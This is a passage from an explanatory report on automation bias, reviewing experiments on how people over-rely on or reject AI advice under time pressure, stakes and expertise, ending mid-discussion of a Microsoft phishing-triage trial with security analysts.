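Measuring automation bias also requires a comparison group that judges the same cases without advice. Suppose 40 per cent of participants give the wrong answer after wrong advice, and 30 per cent of a similar group get the same cases wrong unaided. The advice then accounts for only about 10 percentage points of the error rate, and the rest reflects how hard the cases are.

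Realistic tests are hard to run because good machines are seldom wrong. If a machine errs once in 100 cases, a participant must work through about 1,000 cases to see ten errors. Experimenters usually make the machine much less accurate than a real product. Participants may then become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the experiment may understate automation bias.

Some experiments ask for an answer before showing the advice and then let the participant revise it. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction, but committing to an answer may itself make people harder to sway. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view. Results from this design are therefore not directly comparable with those from experiments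 that show the advice first.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a builder estimates that a job will take 40 days, sees a program's estimate of 60, and settles on 55. The builder has moved 15 of the 20 days towards the program's figure, so the weight of advice is 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice did not change the person's estimate, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely.

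The weight can be misleadingly large or undefined when the builder's first estimate is close to the program's. If the program had said 41 days and the builder had settled on 43, the weight would be 3, although the builder moved by only three days. If the program had said 40, the same as the builder's first estimate, the formula would divide by zero. In a yes-or-no decision, a person who disagrees with the advice can only keep their answer or switch, so researchers count switches instead.

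A high weight isn't necessarily a sign of bias. If the builder's errors and the program's are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight depends on how large their errors usually are:

best weight = (builder's typical error)² / ((builder's typical error)² + (program's typical error)²)

If the builder and the program are both typically off by 10 days, the best weight is 0.5, and the builder's 0.75 gives the program too much influence. If the program is typically off by only 5 days and the builder still by 10, the best weight is 100/125 = 0.8, and 0.75 is slightly too low. Weight of advice therefore measures the program's influence, but judging whether that influence was too great requires comparing the program's accuracy with the builder's.

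### Losing faith after a mistake

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of a less reliable judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports the best-known evidence for it, from five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In three studies, people used application data to predict how well real business students had done. In the other two, they estimated where American states ranked by number of departing air passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same information.

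In four of the studies, some participants first saw the model's forecasts compared with the actual outcomes, some saw a person's, some saw both and some saw neither. In the remaining study, everyone saw both. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the person's. The person was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

The model was the better choice in every study. People's average error was 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90 to 97 per cent larger in forecasts about states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 per cent of them had seen it do better. Seeing a person's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the number who bet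 on the person.

People who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster, so the effect was not a general dislike of algorithms. Participants' pride in their own forecasts cannot fully explain it either, because the effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people forgive human mistakes more readily than a machine's.

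The experiments show that people misjudge which forecaster is better, but participants had to rely entirely on one forecaster's answers. A doctor who refuses to let a program make every decision on a ward might still make good use of its advice on individual patients.

### Cadets and civilians

The study by Kahn and colleagues, cited above on the *Vincennes*, is mainly an experiment on future army officers. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets took a test that members of the public had taken in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from that earlier nine-country sample. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

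Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation that was as likely to be wrong as right, and then kept or changed their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing and training.

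Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft. When the AI was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

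The mistakes may have had little to do with automation. Counting both right and wrong advice, cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1 per cent with a human one. For the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The adviser's testing mattered more to the cadets, who switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Much of what the experiment calls automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice, which cadets showed less often and more selectively than the public.

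The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general measure of trust in AI and were more likely to find it exciting, but they were less likely to believe that it was more accurate than people.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds respectively. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but the figures don't support this. The percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. Cadets would have had to reject correct advice almost nine times out of ten to reach 44 per cent. The count seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer, so there was nothing to change. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about aversion.

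Differences in skill also complicate the comparison between cadets and the public. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive testing. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

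The experiment also does not show that West Point's training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. Cadets are a selected group, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public sample answered three years earlier, when people had less experience of AI tools. The cadets had no experience of command and only a few bonus points in a course at stake. An officer who has used a targeting system for months and nearly always found it right might behave differently. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

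### When disagreeing takes effort

A much larger experiment tested whether people accept more wrong suggestions when rejecting them takes extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a greenhouse gas figure that, "according to the AI", came from the table, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so they could control where the errors fell. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

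Workers who had to type in the right figure when they marked a suggestion as wrong marked fewer suggestions as wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence that mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias, since these workers missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent, though a fuller statistical analysis found no clear difference. In signal detection terms, the extra typing raised the workers' threshold for rejecting a suggestion but had little effect on their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

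The type of error made a larger difference. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors in which the digits were wrong, but 31 per cent of those that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show how many of the missed errors of the second type were due to automation bias. Many of these workers might have chosen the wrong figure anyway.

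Among the 1,230 participants who had also completed a survey on their attitudes, those with a favourable view of AI let more errors through, and sceptics were more accurate. This is a correlation, and whatever made some participants sceptical might also have made them careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect.

Beck and colleagues also varied the first three suggestions, making them all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. This made no meaningful difference to how workers judged the remaining seven, which seems to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people turn against a model after seeing it err. The likely explanation is that Dietvorst's participants saw the true answer after each forecast, while Beck's workers had to spot the errors themselves and may have missed some.

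### Are experts less prone to it?

Results from crowd workers paid a small fee to read emissions tables may tell us little about doctors or engineers. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations, and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant knowledge, such as medical students, but gave them work unlike their own. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job, including all four studies that found none.

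This count is imprecise because the list of nine includes one study twice, and Ziadeh and Knoche's groups add up to ten. Counting studies this way also treats a failure to find an effect as evidence that none exists, although a small study can easily miss a real effect.

If the pattern is real, it has several possible explanations. Experts can often spot a wrong recommendation on their own, and people care more about work they are responsible for. The tasks also differed, since most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict an uncertain future. The two studies that gave experts unfamiliar work suggest that general expertise isn't enough, but two studies are too few to be sure.

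It is reasonable to expect experts to be less prone to automation bias on familiar tasks, but not to assume that they are free of it. The Allegheny County call workers described earlier were doing their own jobs and resisted many faulty scores, but the airline pilots made errors in a simulation of work they knew well. A direct test would give the same professionals both familiar and unfamiliar cases, with some wrong advice in each set, and compare them with colleagues who received no advice. Only twelve of the papers that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed tested a system on the experts it was meant for.

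### Why better machines can make it worse

More accurate software does not necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. People who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to check it and less practice at recognising a failure. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because users of a machine with varying accuracy also see repeatedly that it can fail.

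"More errors" can also be misleading, because a more accurate machine gives people fewer wrong outputs to accept. Suppose a machine is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases and its reviewer misses 30 per cent of those errors, so 30 get through. An improved version is wrong in only 20 cases, but the reviewer now relies on it heavily and misses 80 per cent of the errors, so 16 get through. Automation bias is much worse, yet there are about half as many bad decisions. The number of missed errors rises only if the reviewer's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the machine's error rate shrinks. If the machine's error rate halves, for instance, the miss rate has to more than double, which is impossible for a reviewer who already misses over half.

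Some of this reduced checking is sensible. Suppose that checking an output takes a minute and reveals any error, while fixing an uncaught error takes an hour. Checking then saves time only if the machine is wrong more than once in 60 cases. If a new version cuts the error rate from one in 20 to one in 100, a worker who stops checking will miss every remaining error but still save time overall. If a missed error could kill a patient, however, checking would be worth the minute even if the machine were wrong only once in 10,000 cases.

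## What time pressure does to people who use AI advice

Under a deadline, time spent checking one output leaves less time for the next, so people have a good reason to check less. But hurry may also change how people think, leading them to follow advice more than the time saved can justify.

### Narrowed attention and early stopping

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, use earlier psychological research to explain the effects of time pressure. The stress of a deadline narrows attention. People become less vigilant, hold less in working memory, use less of the available evidence and settle on an answer too soon. According to the theory of anchoring, people make an estimate by starting from the first figure they see, the anchor, and adjusting it step by step as they consider the evidence. Each step takes effort,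 so people with little time take fewer steps and end up closer to the anchor.

Suppose a steward has to estimate the size of a crowd from a photograph of 120 people, and a program's estimate is 200. She starts from that number, and each time she examines part of the photograph, she closes half the gap between her current estimate and the truth, so her estimate falls to 160, then 140, then 130. If she only has time to examine one part, she reports 160.

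Now suppose she has to commit to her own estimate before seeing the program's, and she says 110. Her figure is now the anchor, and under time pressure she stays close to it. This protects her when the program is wrong. But if she had said 60 and the program had correctly said 120, she would have stayed close to 60.

A deadline should therefore make people accept more wrong advice when they see the advice first, and reject more good advice when they see it after answering. If the machine is wrong, showing its advice first is the more dangerous order. This prediction assumes, however, that the deadline leaves the person's own first answer intact. Someone who had only a glance at the photograph has good reason to doubt their own figure and take the program's. (Tennis officials judging a fast serve also have very little time, but they have no machine advice to anchor on.)

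### The alien-medicine experiments

Swaroop and colleagues tested the prediction on online participants who prescribed medicine for sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored one point and the second-best scored half a point. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so its average score was 0.70. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle, while others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

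The time pressure came from two on-screen timers, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. The 60-second timer turned red at zero and kept counting, but participants could still answer.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Participants who saw the advice first accepted 51 per cent of flawed recommendations without the timers and 56 per cent with them. Chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.13, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up 13 per cent of the time if the timers had no effect). But the effects of time pressure carried over into later untimed blocks. People who had begun without timers worked faster in their second untimed block than in their first, and behaved much as they had under pressure. The untimed blocks were therefore a poor guide to how people behave when nobody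 has rushed them.

For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues assigned 316 new participants to work either with or without timers for a single 20-minute block.

| Help from the AI | Score, untimed | Score, timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Flawed advice accepted, untimed | Flawed advice accepted, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
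| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after answering | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the advice before answering, the timers raised acceptance of flawed recommendations from 41 to 59 per cent (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that a deadline can increase automation bias. When the advice came after they had answered, acceptance rose only from 36 to 44 per cent, which Swaroop and colleagues call a marginal increase. If people under time pressure anchored on their own answers, acceptance should have fallen, but the timers also rushed those answers, which may have left people less sure of them.

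However, the order of advice made little difference to the average score. People who accepted recommendations quickly also accepted the good ones, which were more common.

Some participants accepted flawed advice much more often than others, and their behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second. Swaroop and colleagues also looked at timed participants who received a random mix of the three kinds of help. On hard puzzles, the half of these participants who accepted flawed advice most often scored 55 per cent when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster with advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, but it suggests that requiring everyone to answer first would slow down many people who don't need the rule.

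### Rushing the first look or the final decision

People solving the alien puzzles were rushed throughout. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to form their own answer from the time they then had to weigh the AI's suggestion. Participants solved spatial problems and estimated counts. The effect of giving them less time to form a first answer depended on the task. They tended to keep their first answers, but were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision.

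This fits the idea that people anchor on their own answer and need time to move away from it. A deadline at the final stage can therefore make people rely on a machine less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people forecasting students' performance saw an AI's prediction at the start. Those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to whichever answer came first.

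Other results fit less well. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. In the timed rounds, they earned a bonus only for a correct answer within 30 seconds. If rushed participants were anchored on their own answers, they should have resisted wrong advice more firmly.

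When the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, rushed participants were less likely to resist wrong advice and also less likely to accept correct advice. Time pressure seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, not just more or less willing to accept it. In a fuller statistical model, however, time pressure was clearly linked only to weaker resistance to wrong advice. The explanations may have made matters worse, because ChatGPT could write one for either verdict on the same review.

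These participants also had little to guide their judgments. People do barely better than chance at this task, and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right only half the time. Participants took about 20 seconds per review in the timed rounds and 30 in the others, so they hurried more than the time limit required.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The participants in the alien and hotel experiments were online workers with no expertise in the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Pathologists routinely make this estimate by eye to decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. The participants first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on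 the screen. In each session, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert's estimate moved towards the AI's, using a version of weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Reliance on the AI was about 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under five years in the field to over 15. The countdown raised reliance by about as much as being one step lower on that scale.

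*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a nearly identical rise, from 0.49 to 0.55, but its figures appear to come from the same experiment, so they aren't independent confirmation. It also reports that participants' confidence hardly changed, averaging 3.63 out of 5 under time pressure and 3.65 without it.

Wrong advice reversed correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each, or about 7 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it put the sample on the right side of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the risk when the AI was wrong must have been higher. Across all 560 assessments, wrong advice reversed 38 correct judgements and correct advice reversed 29 wrong ones. The advice therefore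 did slightly more harm than good on this measure, even though it reduced the average error overall.

Time pressure may have made the harmful reversals worse. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each group, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for statistical significance.

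Even the rise in reliance is hard to interpret. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so the measure also includes ordinary variation between two estimates made two weeks apart, and hurried estimates probably vary more. The experts also had reason to give the AI more weight when rushed, because their average error when working alone was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If the AI's typical error was 14 points, the formula for the best weight of advice gives 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, the same as the experts' actual weights. The exact match depends on the assumed 14 points, but a rise of this size could be a sensible response to becoming less accurate.

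Earlier research is just as mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. A study of shoppers' price judgements found no clear effect of time pressure on anchoring. The experiments differ in when the advice appears, which stage the deadline shortens and how good people are without help, so time pressure is unlikely to have the same effect in all of them. A countdown may also poorly imitate the pressure of a long queue of cases, which security analysts face.

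### Recommendations in an emergency

In an emergency, advice may arrive too late to anchor clinicians' judgment. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. Participants listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a screen summarised the findings as they came in, and in the rest it also showed recommendations after the report ended. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

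The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive (p = 0.15), so these results don't establish that adding recommendations works better than showing the summary alone.

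The clinicians often made up their minds early. In about a third of the decisions for which the system had a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before it appeared. Clinicians who had answered before seeing a recommendation usually kept their answer, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. They saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two. In six others, they had not yet answered and then gave the wrong answer. After seeing a correct recommendation, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 decisions and kept a wrong answer in 51.

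Some of the apparent benefit may not have come from the recommendations. Final answers chosen while the report was still playing were correct 64 per cent of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55 per cent in those with only the summary, although the two screens worked the same way up to that point. Part of this gap arises because some people replaced wrong early answers after seeing a recommendation, so those early answers were not counted. The rest could be due to chance or differences between the cases.

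Every participant worked under time pressure, so the experiment compares kinds of help under that pressure but can't show the effect of the pressure itself. It does illustrate a difficulty with showing advice first in an emergency. An early recommendation is based on less information about the patient, but the team may have already decided by the time a later one appears.

### A chatbot at the start or at the end

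In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied when to provide help on a longer task. They had 393 people play a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant, and write an essay defending their decision. Depending on their group, they could ask a chatbot about the documents during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents.

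| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than the group that got it at the end, but not significantly better than people who never had it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that the extra 20 minutes helped some groups more than others. People who began alone gained three to four points, while those who began with the chatbot gained only about one.

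The chatbot's early answers may have anchored the whole essay. People given 30 minutes rather than 10 produced about two more arguments of their own if they began alone, but hardly any more if they began with the chatbot. Those who had the chatbot throughout also remembered fewer of the documents' main points than those who never had it.

This experiment suggests that showing AI output first is most useful when people wouldn't otherwise have time to read the material. In that situation, they are also least able to notice if the output is wrong. The experiment did not measure automation bias, because the chatbot had no planted errors and the researchers never caught it misrepresenting a document in testing.

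### Whether higher stakes protect people

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people check more carefully when a mistake would have more serious consequences. With no time limit, 52 online participants diagnosed a bone disease in computer-generated creatures. Half read that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus for poor accuracy. The others read that it was life-threatening and had £4.50 at risk.

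The higher-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis with AI support but was no more accurate. It also gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong, a small-to-medium difference. A stricter measure counted only cases where participants had been right before seeing wrong advice. In those cases, the typical participant kept the right answer 33 per cent of the time with high stakes and 42 per cent with low stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Both groups rated the task as equally important, so the higher stakes may not have felt much higher. The experiment is weak evidence that high stakes make people defer more to AI, and it does not suggest that they make people defer less.

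Haduong and Smith's experiment with hotel reviews had similar results. In some rounds, participants earned 50 cents for each right answer and lost 80 cents for each wrong one. Under the threat of a loss, resistance to wrong advice fell by 6 per cent among people who saw no explanation and by 8 per cent among those who saw one written by ChatGPT. The researchers had expected the threat to improve people's use of advice.

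Some users say they are more careful with AI output when more is at stake, and less careful when they are rushed. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom used agents that write and test code on their own. One would not use AI output directly for a high-priority task but readily did so for minor ones. Another said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless", and accepted lower quality to finish the work. A third said that when really busy they "might not even realize" they had stopped checking.

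People who don't notice when they stop checking may overstate how careful they are. In a separate laboratory study, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers code from an AI agent, some of it with errors that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants missed these errors in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the error and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it. The study imposed no time pressure, and fixing an error takes time, so the difference doesn't show that haste caused the misses.

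### When to follow the machine

A deadline can strengthen the case for deferring to a machine, because hurry often makes people less accurate. In the second alien experiment, people without help scored 0.66 when unhurried, only slightly below the AI's 0.70, but 0.51 with the timers. Copying every recommendation, including the flawed ones, would then have been much better than working alone. Participants who saw the advice first did better still, at 0.74, so they were not simply copying.

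Speed also matters when more cases are waiting. At the average pace in the timed condition, a participant who saw the advice first would complete about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn roughly 22 points, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points for one who had to answer before seeing it. The first participant would also accept about seven flawed recommendations, and the second about four. Showing the advice first is probably better if patients are dying while they wait for treatment, but three more bad prescriptions could outweigh the time saved if the wrong medicine can kill.

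## Automation bias among security analysts

Much of a security analyst's work is deciding which warnings to ignore, and many analysts now start from an AI's verdict. The strongest evidence on how these verdicts affect analysts comes from a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own product. A study of real tickets at a university shows how analysts use AI in ordinary work, but not how many attacks they miss.

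### From alert to closed ticket

A SOC's detection software raises an alert when activity matches one of its rules, such as when a laptop contacts an internet address with a bad reputation. Triage is the first sorting of these alerts into those to close and those to investigate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes triage at a large university, where two of the researchers joined the SOC as first-line analysts during 14 months of fieldwork.

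The analyst looks up the outside address in several databases of known threats. She then searches the network's logs for the computer that contacted it, matches that computer's temporary network address to a device, and finds the device's owner. Each step uses a different system, so she spends much of her shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small part deciding whether the activity is an attack. She then either passes the case to a more senior colleague or attaches a report with her evidence and conclusion and closes the ticket (the record of the case).

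*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports that security operations centers receive thousands of alerts a day. A typical team has two to ten people. In the university study, the median ticket took 11.5 minutes with an AI's help, including interruptions. At that pace, an analyst would close about 40 tickets in an eight-hour shift.

A false alarm usually takes up some of an analyst's time but does little other harm, because whoever investigates it finds nothing and closes it. A missed attack leaves an intruder in the network, and people have little reason to reopen a closed ticket. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff. One argued that wrongly locking an account is "not a big deal" because an administrator can unlock it the next day, but another pointed out that wrongly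 cutting off a critical server disrupts the business. False alarms therefore do little harm mainly when someone investigates them before acting.

Analysts also make mistakes without any AI. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC judged six cases based on real alarms from that SOC. In one case, the company's own security scanner had set off alarms during a scheduled scan of the network. The analysts classified 83 per cent of cases correctly, but only 39 per cent of their explanations gave the real cause. An analyst who classifies a case correctly without knowing its cause may struggle to spot the flaw in an AI's plausible explanation, although the study didn't test this.

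### Microsoft's phishing trial

Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and analysts then sort through them, though most are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that does this sorting. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the agent with 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono works for Microsoft, so the vendor designed the trial and interpreted the results.

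The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes. He gave ten malicious emails a "not malicious" verdict, with an explanation adapted to fit each email, and gave five harmless emails a "malicious" verdict.

Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent's verdicts were right for four malicious emails and 19 harmless ones, and wrong for one of each. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups.

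| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | None |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the AI called malicious came first | Hidden, with no mention of AI |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the AI called malicious came first | Shown, with an explanation |

The Aware group also read that about 80 per cent of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95 per cent of its benign verdicts were correct. These figures matched the errors planted in each queue, where four of the five malicious verdicts and 19 of the 20 benign ones were correct.

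The next table compares the mistakes that analysts made with and without the verdicts.

| Email | AI verdict | Wrong answers, Aware | Wrong answers, Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Benign (right) | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious | Benign (wrong) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

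When the agent wrongly called an attack benign, 46 per cent of analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17 per cent of analysts without AI. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these figures represent about 26 of 56 people and nine of 52. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 to 46 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it.

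The order of the emails may explain part of the gap. Analysts in the Aware group always saw this email after the five that the AI had called malicious, when they may have been tired or expecting few more attacks. The Control group could see it anywhere in the queue. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the AI's verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from the effect of seeing the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report it.

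Wrong malicious verdicts had no statistically significant effect on errors. Bono concludes that analysts didn't simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts, and notes that the Aware group spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails than the Control group did. But the error comparison also used one email per analyst, and the data are consistent with anything from a 13-point fall in errors to a 25-point rise, so a substantial bias in this direction is possible too. The timing evidence is also weak. The paper's table lists times of about two or three seconds for malicious and harmless emails but more than 50 seconds for all emails together, so at least some of its units must be wrong and only the percentage differences are usable.

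The verdicts also prevented many mistakes. When the agent correctly called an email benign, the share of analysts who raised a false alarm fell from 35 to 14 per cent. Across all emails with a benign verdict, sensitivity (*d*′) was 1.34 in the Control group and 1.18 in the Aware group, a small difference given how few missed attacks there were. Benign verdicts mainly raised analysts' threshold for calling an email malicious.

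Analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than their senior colleagues did. Bono attributes the difference to junior staff spending more of their working day on reported phishing, so practice at this task may matter more than years in the profession.

### Why accepting a benign verdict could pay

Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email. Bono chose these numbers because missed attacks do more harm than false alarms. But together with the stated 95 per cent reliability, this scoring made it sensible to accept a benign verdict without checking the email.

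An analyst who accepts such a verdict without inspecting the email can expect 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 points. Calling the email malicious without inspecting it earns 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 points on average. An analyst who inspected every email and never made a mistake would average 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15 points, just 0.20 more than one who accepted every verdict without inspection.

Because real analysts make mistakes, the table uses the trial's error rates to estimate the average score for a whole queue, out of a possible 40 points.

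| Strategy | 5 emails the AI called malicious | 20 emails the AI called benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every AI verdict | 16.0 | 19.0 | 35.0 |
| Judge like the Aware group | 14.5 | 18.5 | 33.0 |
| Judge like the Control group | 13.6 | 15.7 | 29.3 |

An analyst who copied the agent would have outperformed the average analyst in either group and finished much faster. Speed affected pay because Bono ranked analysts on speed and accuracy, multiplied the two percentile scores, and paid $85 to the top tenth. Anyone who finished in good faith but ranked outside the top 30 per cent got $35.

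This makes it hard to call the 46 per cent miss rate irrational. Analysts without AI found 83 per cent of the same kind of emails, so the evidence of an attack was available, but the Aware group had good reason not to spend long looking for it. The trial is strong evidence that a wrong benign verdict makes analysts miss more attacks, but weaker evidence that they gave the verdict too much weight.

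The same behaviour could be a serious error in a real SOC. When the scoring makes a missed attack four times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should call an email malicious if the chance of an attack exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. The chance is 5 per cent after the machine gives a benign verdict, so the analyst needs fairly strong evidence to overrule it. If a missed attack were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off would be about 1 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance would be far too high to close the email unread.

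### Should software close benign reports by itself?

Microsoft's product closes emails it judges benign, so analysts never see them. Bono defends this practice partly by citing the trial. He argues that analysts tend to agree with benign verdicts anyway, so showing them these emails takes a lot of time and brings little benefit.

But analysts who agree too often can still catch some of the agent's mistakes. The share of all attacks that they recover is:

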